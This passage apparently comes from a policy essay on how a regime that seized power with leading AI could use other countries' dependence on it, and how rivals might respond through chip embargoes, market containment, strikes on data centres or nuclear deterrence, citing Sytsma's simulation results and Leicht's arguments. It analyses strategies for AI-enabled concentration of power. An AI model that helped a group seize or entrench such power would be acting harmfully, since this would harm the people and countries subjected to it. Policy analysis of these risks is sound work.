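The model offers little guidance on whether to trade. It treats the two sides as separate economies producing a single good, with no explicit trade between them apart from capital flows. Copying appears only in the rates at which the gaps close, so the model does not separate copying through sales from copying through theft. Because there is only one good, it also cannot represent a shortage of a vital part. Sytsma notes that exports of AI-intensive products might benefit both sides while giving the follower less reason to develop its own. The main model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and reliably does what its owners want.

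### When others depend on the regime's AI

A regime with the best AI could use other countries' dependence on that AI to keep trade open. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that most countries will never build leading AI systems, and that those without access could fall steadily behind. They would still face AI's risks, such as AI-assisted crime and competition from foreign firms with better models.

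In 2026, the American government and AI companies showed how easily access to AI models could become unequal. Anthropic released its Mythos model in April to selected customers, which at first included no foreign companies or governments. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start, and in June the export directive cut off foreign customers for a time.

How much leverage a supplier gains by withholding AI depends on how much better its AI is than the best alternative. Suppose leading AI raises a country's output by 10%, and an open-weight model it can run at home would raise output by 8%. Losing the leading model would then reduce its output by only about 2%. The loss could be much larger where AI systems compete directly. Leicht points out that no fixed level of capability is good enough in cyber defence or financial trading, because the level needed depends on how capable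 the opponent's AI is.

Each use of this power would encourage customers to find or build substitutes. Allied governments could try to build a leading model together, perhaps for about $500 billion over four years. A large group of rich countries could afford that, but they would need about 3 million advanced chips and would struggle to justify the cost to their treasuries. They might spend the money anyway if a regime seized power in Washington and threatened to withdraw its AI.

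Leicht advises such countries against trying to replace American AI. Their firms would have to use worse tools and would become less competitive, so governments would have to protect one industry after another. Taiwan and South Korea protected some industries early on and later returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than their competitors at the time. Countries that shut out leading AI would grow more slowly, and their exports would buy a shrinking share of what the leaders produced. An AI-empowered regime that fell behind in isolation would have the same problem when it tried to reopen.

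Leicht recommends instead that countries bargain with what they have. They could host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the models, or strengthen their position in lithography, memory chips and precision manufacturing. A regime in Washington would gain computing capacity from every data centre abroad, but the host government could seize it.

The regime's threat to switch off its AI services would also take effect much sooner than an embargo on chips and spare parts. The harm would be greatest at the start, before customers had moved to other models. The regime would therefore have its strongest bargaining position in the first weeks, which would be a good time to seek a long-term supply agreement.

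### How rivals might respond

Rivals that expected the regime to outgrow them would have good reason to act early. In the example of the two blocs, the larger economy is 1.5 times the size of the smaller one at the start, 2.25 times after ten years and six times after 15. A response that was feasible for the smaller bloc in the first year might be hopeless by the fifteenth.

Sytsma tested two responses on the runs that produced a hundredfold lead, starting each response when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to add hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold leads that the strongest version of each response prevented within 20 years.

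| Response | If AI strongly improves itself | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When the follower began denial earlier, the 12% rose to about 25%. The last column rests on only about 80 runs. Sytsma also represents each policy by changing a few numbers, and does not model smuggling or allies that abandon the policy. Still, the difference between the columns makes sense, because an embargo can slow a regime that must keep adding hardware every year, while it has much less effect on AI that keeps improving on the chips the regime already has.

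An embargo also needs many governments to cooperate. The regime could offer cheap AI services or new medicines to whichever country stopped cooperating first, and each government might hope that the others would bear the cost. Since nobody would know how fast the regime would grow, a cautious government could easily put off a decision until it was too late.

Some rivals might consider force, because large data centres and power stations are easy to find. In June 1981 an Israeli air raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it began operating, but Iraq then expanded a secret weapons programme. An attack on a regime's data centres might likewise delay the regime but also convince it to hide or disperse the next ones.

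An embargo can also lead its target to attack first. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States before the American government cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. Japan's reserves would have lasted perhaps two years, and less in a major war. Its leaders attacked in December, while they still had fuel. A regime whose chips were wearing out might also decide to attack before its position got worse.

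Nuclear weapons would make both the regime and its rivals more careful. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both could respond with nuclear weapons. So economic dominance might not give a regime control over nuclear-armed rivals. A group that seized power in Washington or Beijing would also have nuclear weapons to protect it from attack, while a regime in a country without them would have to get through its weakest years some other way.

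A large technological lead might eventually weaken this deterrence, for example by allowing a state to find and destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss how producing twice as much as a rival could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Rivals that believed this would have a reason to act while their own weapons still deterred attack.
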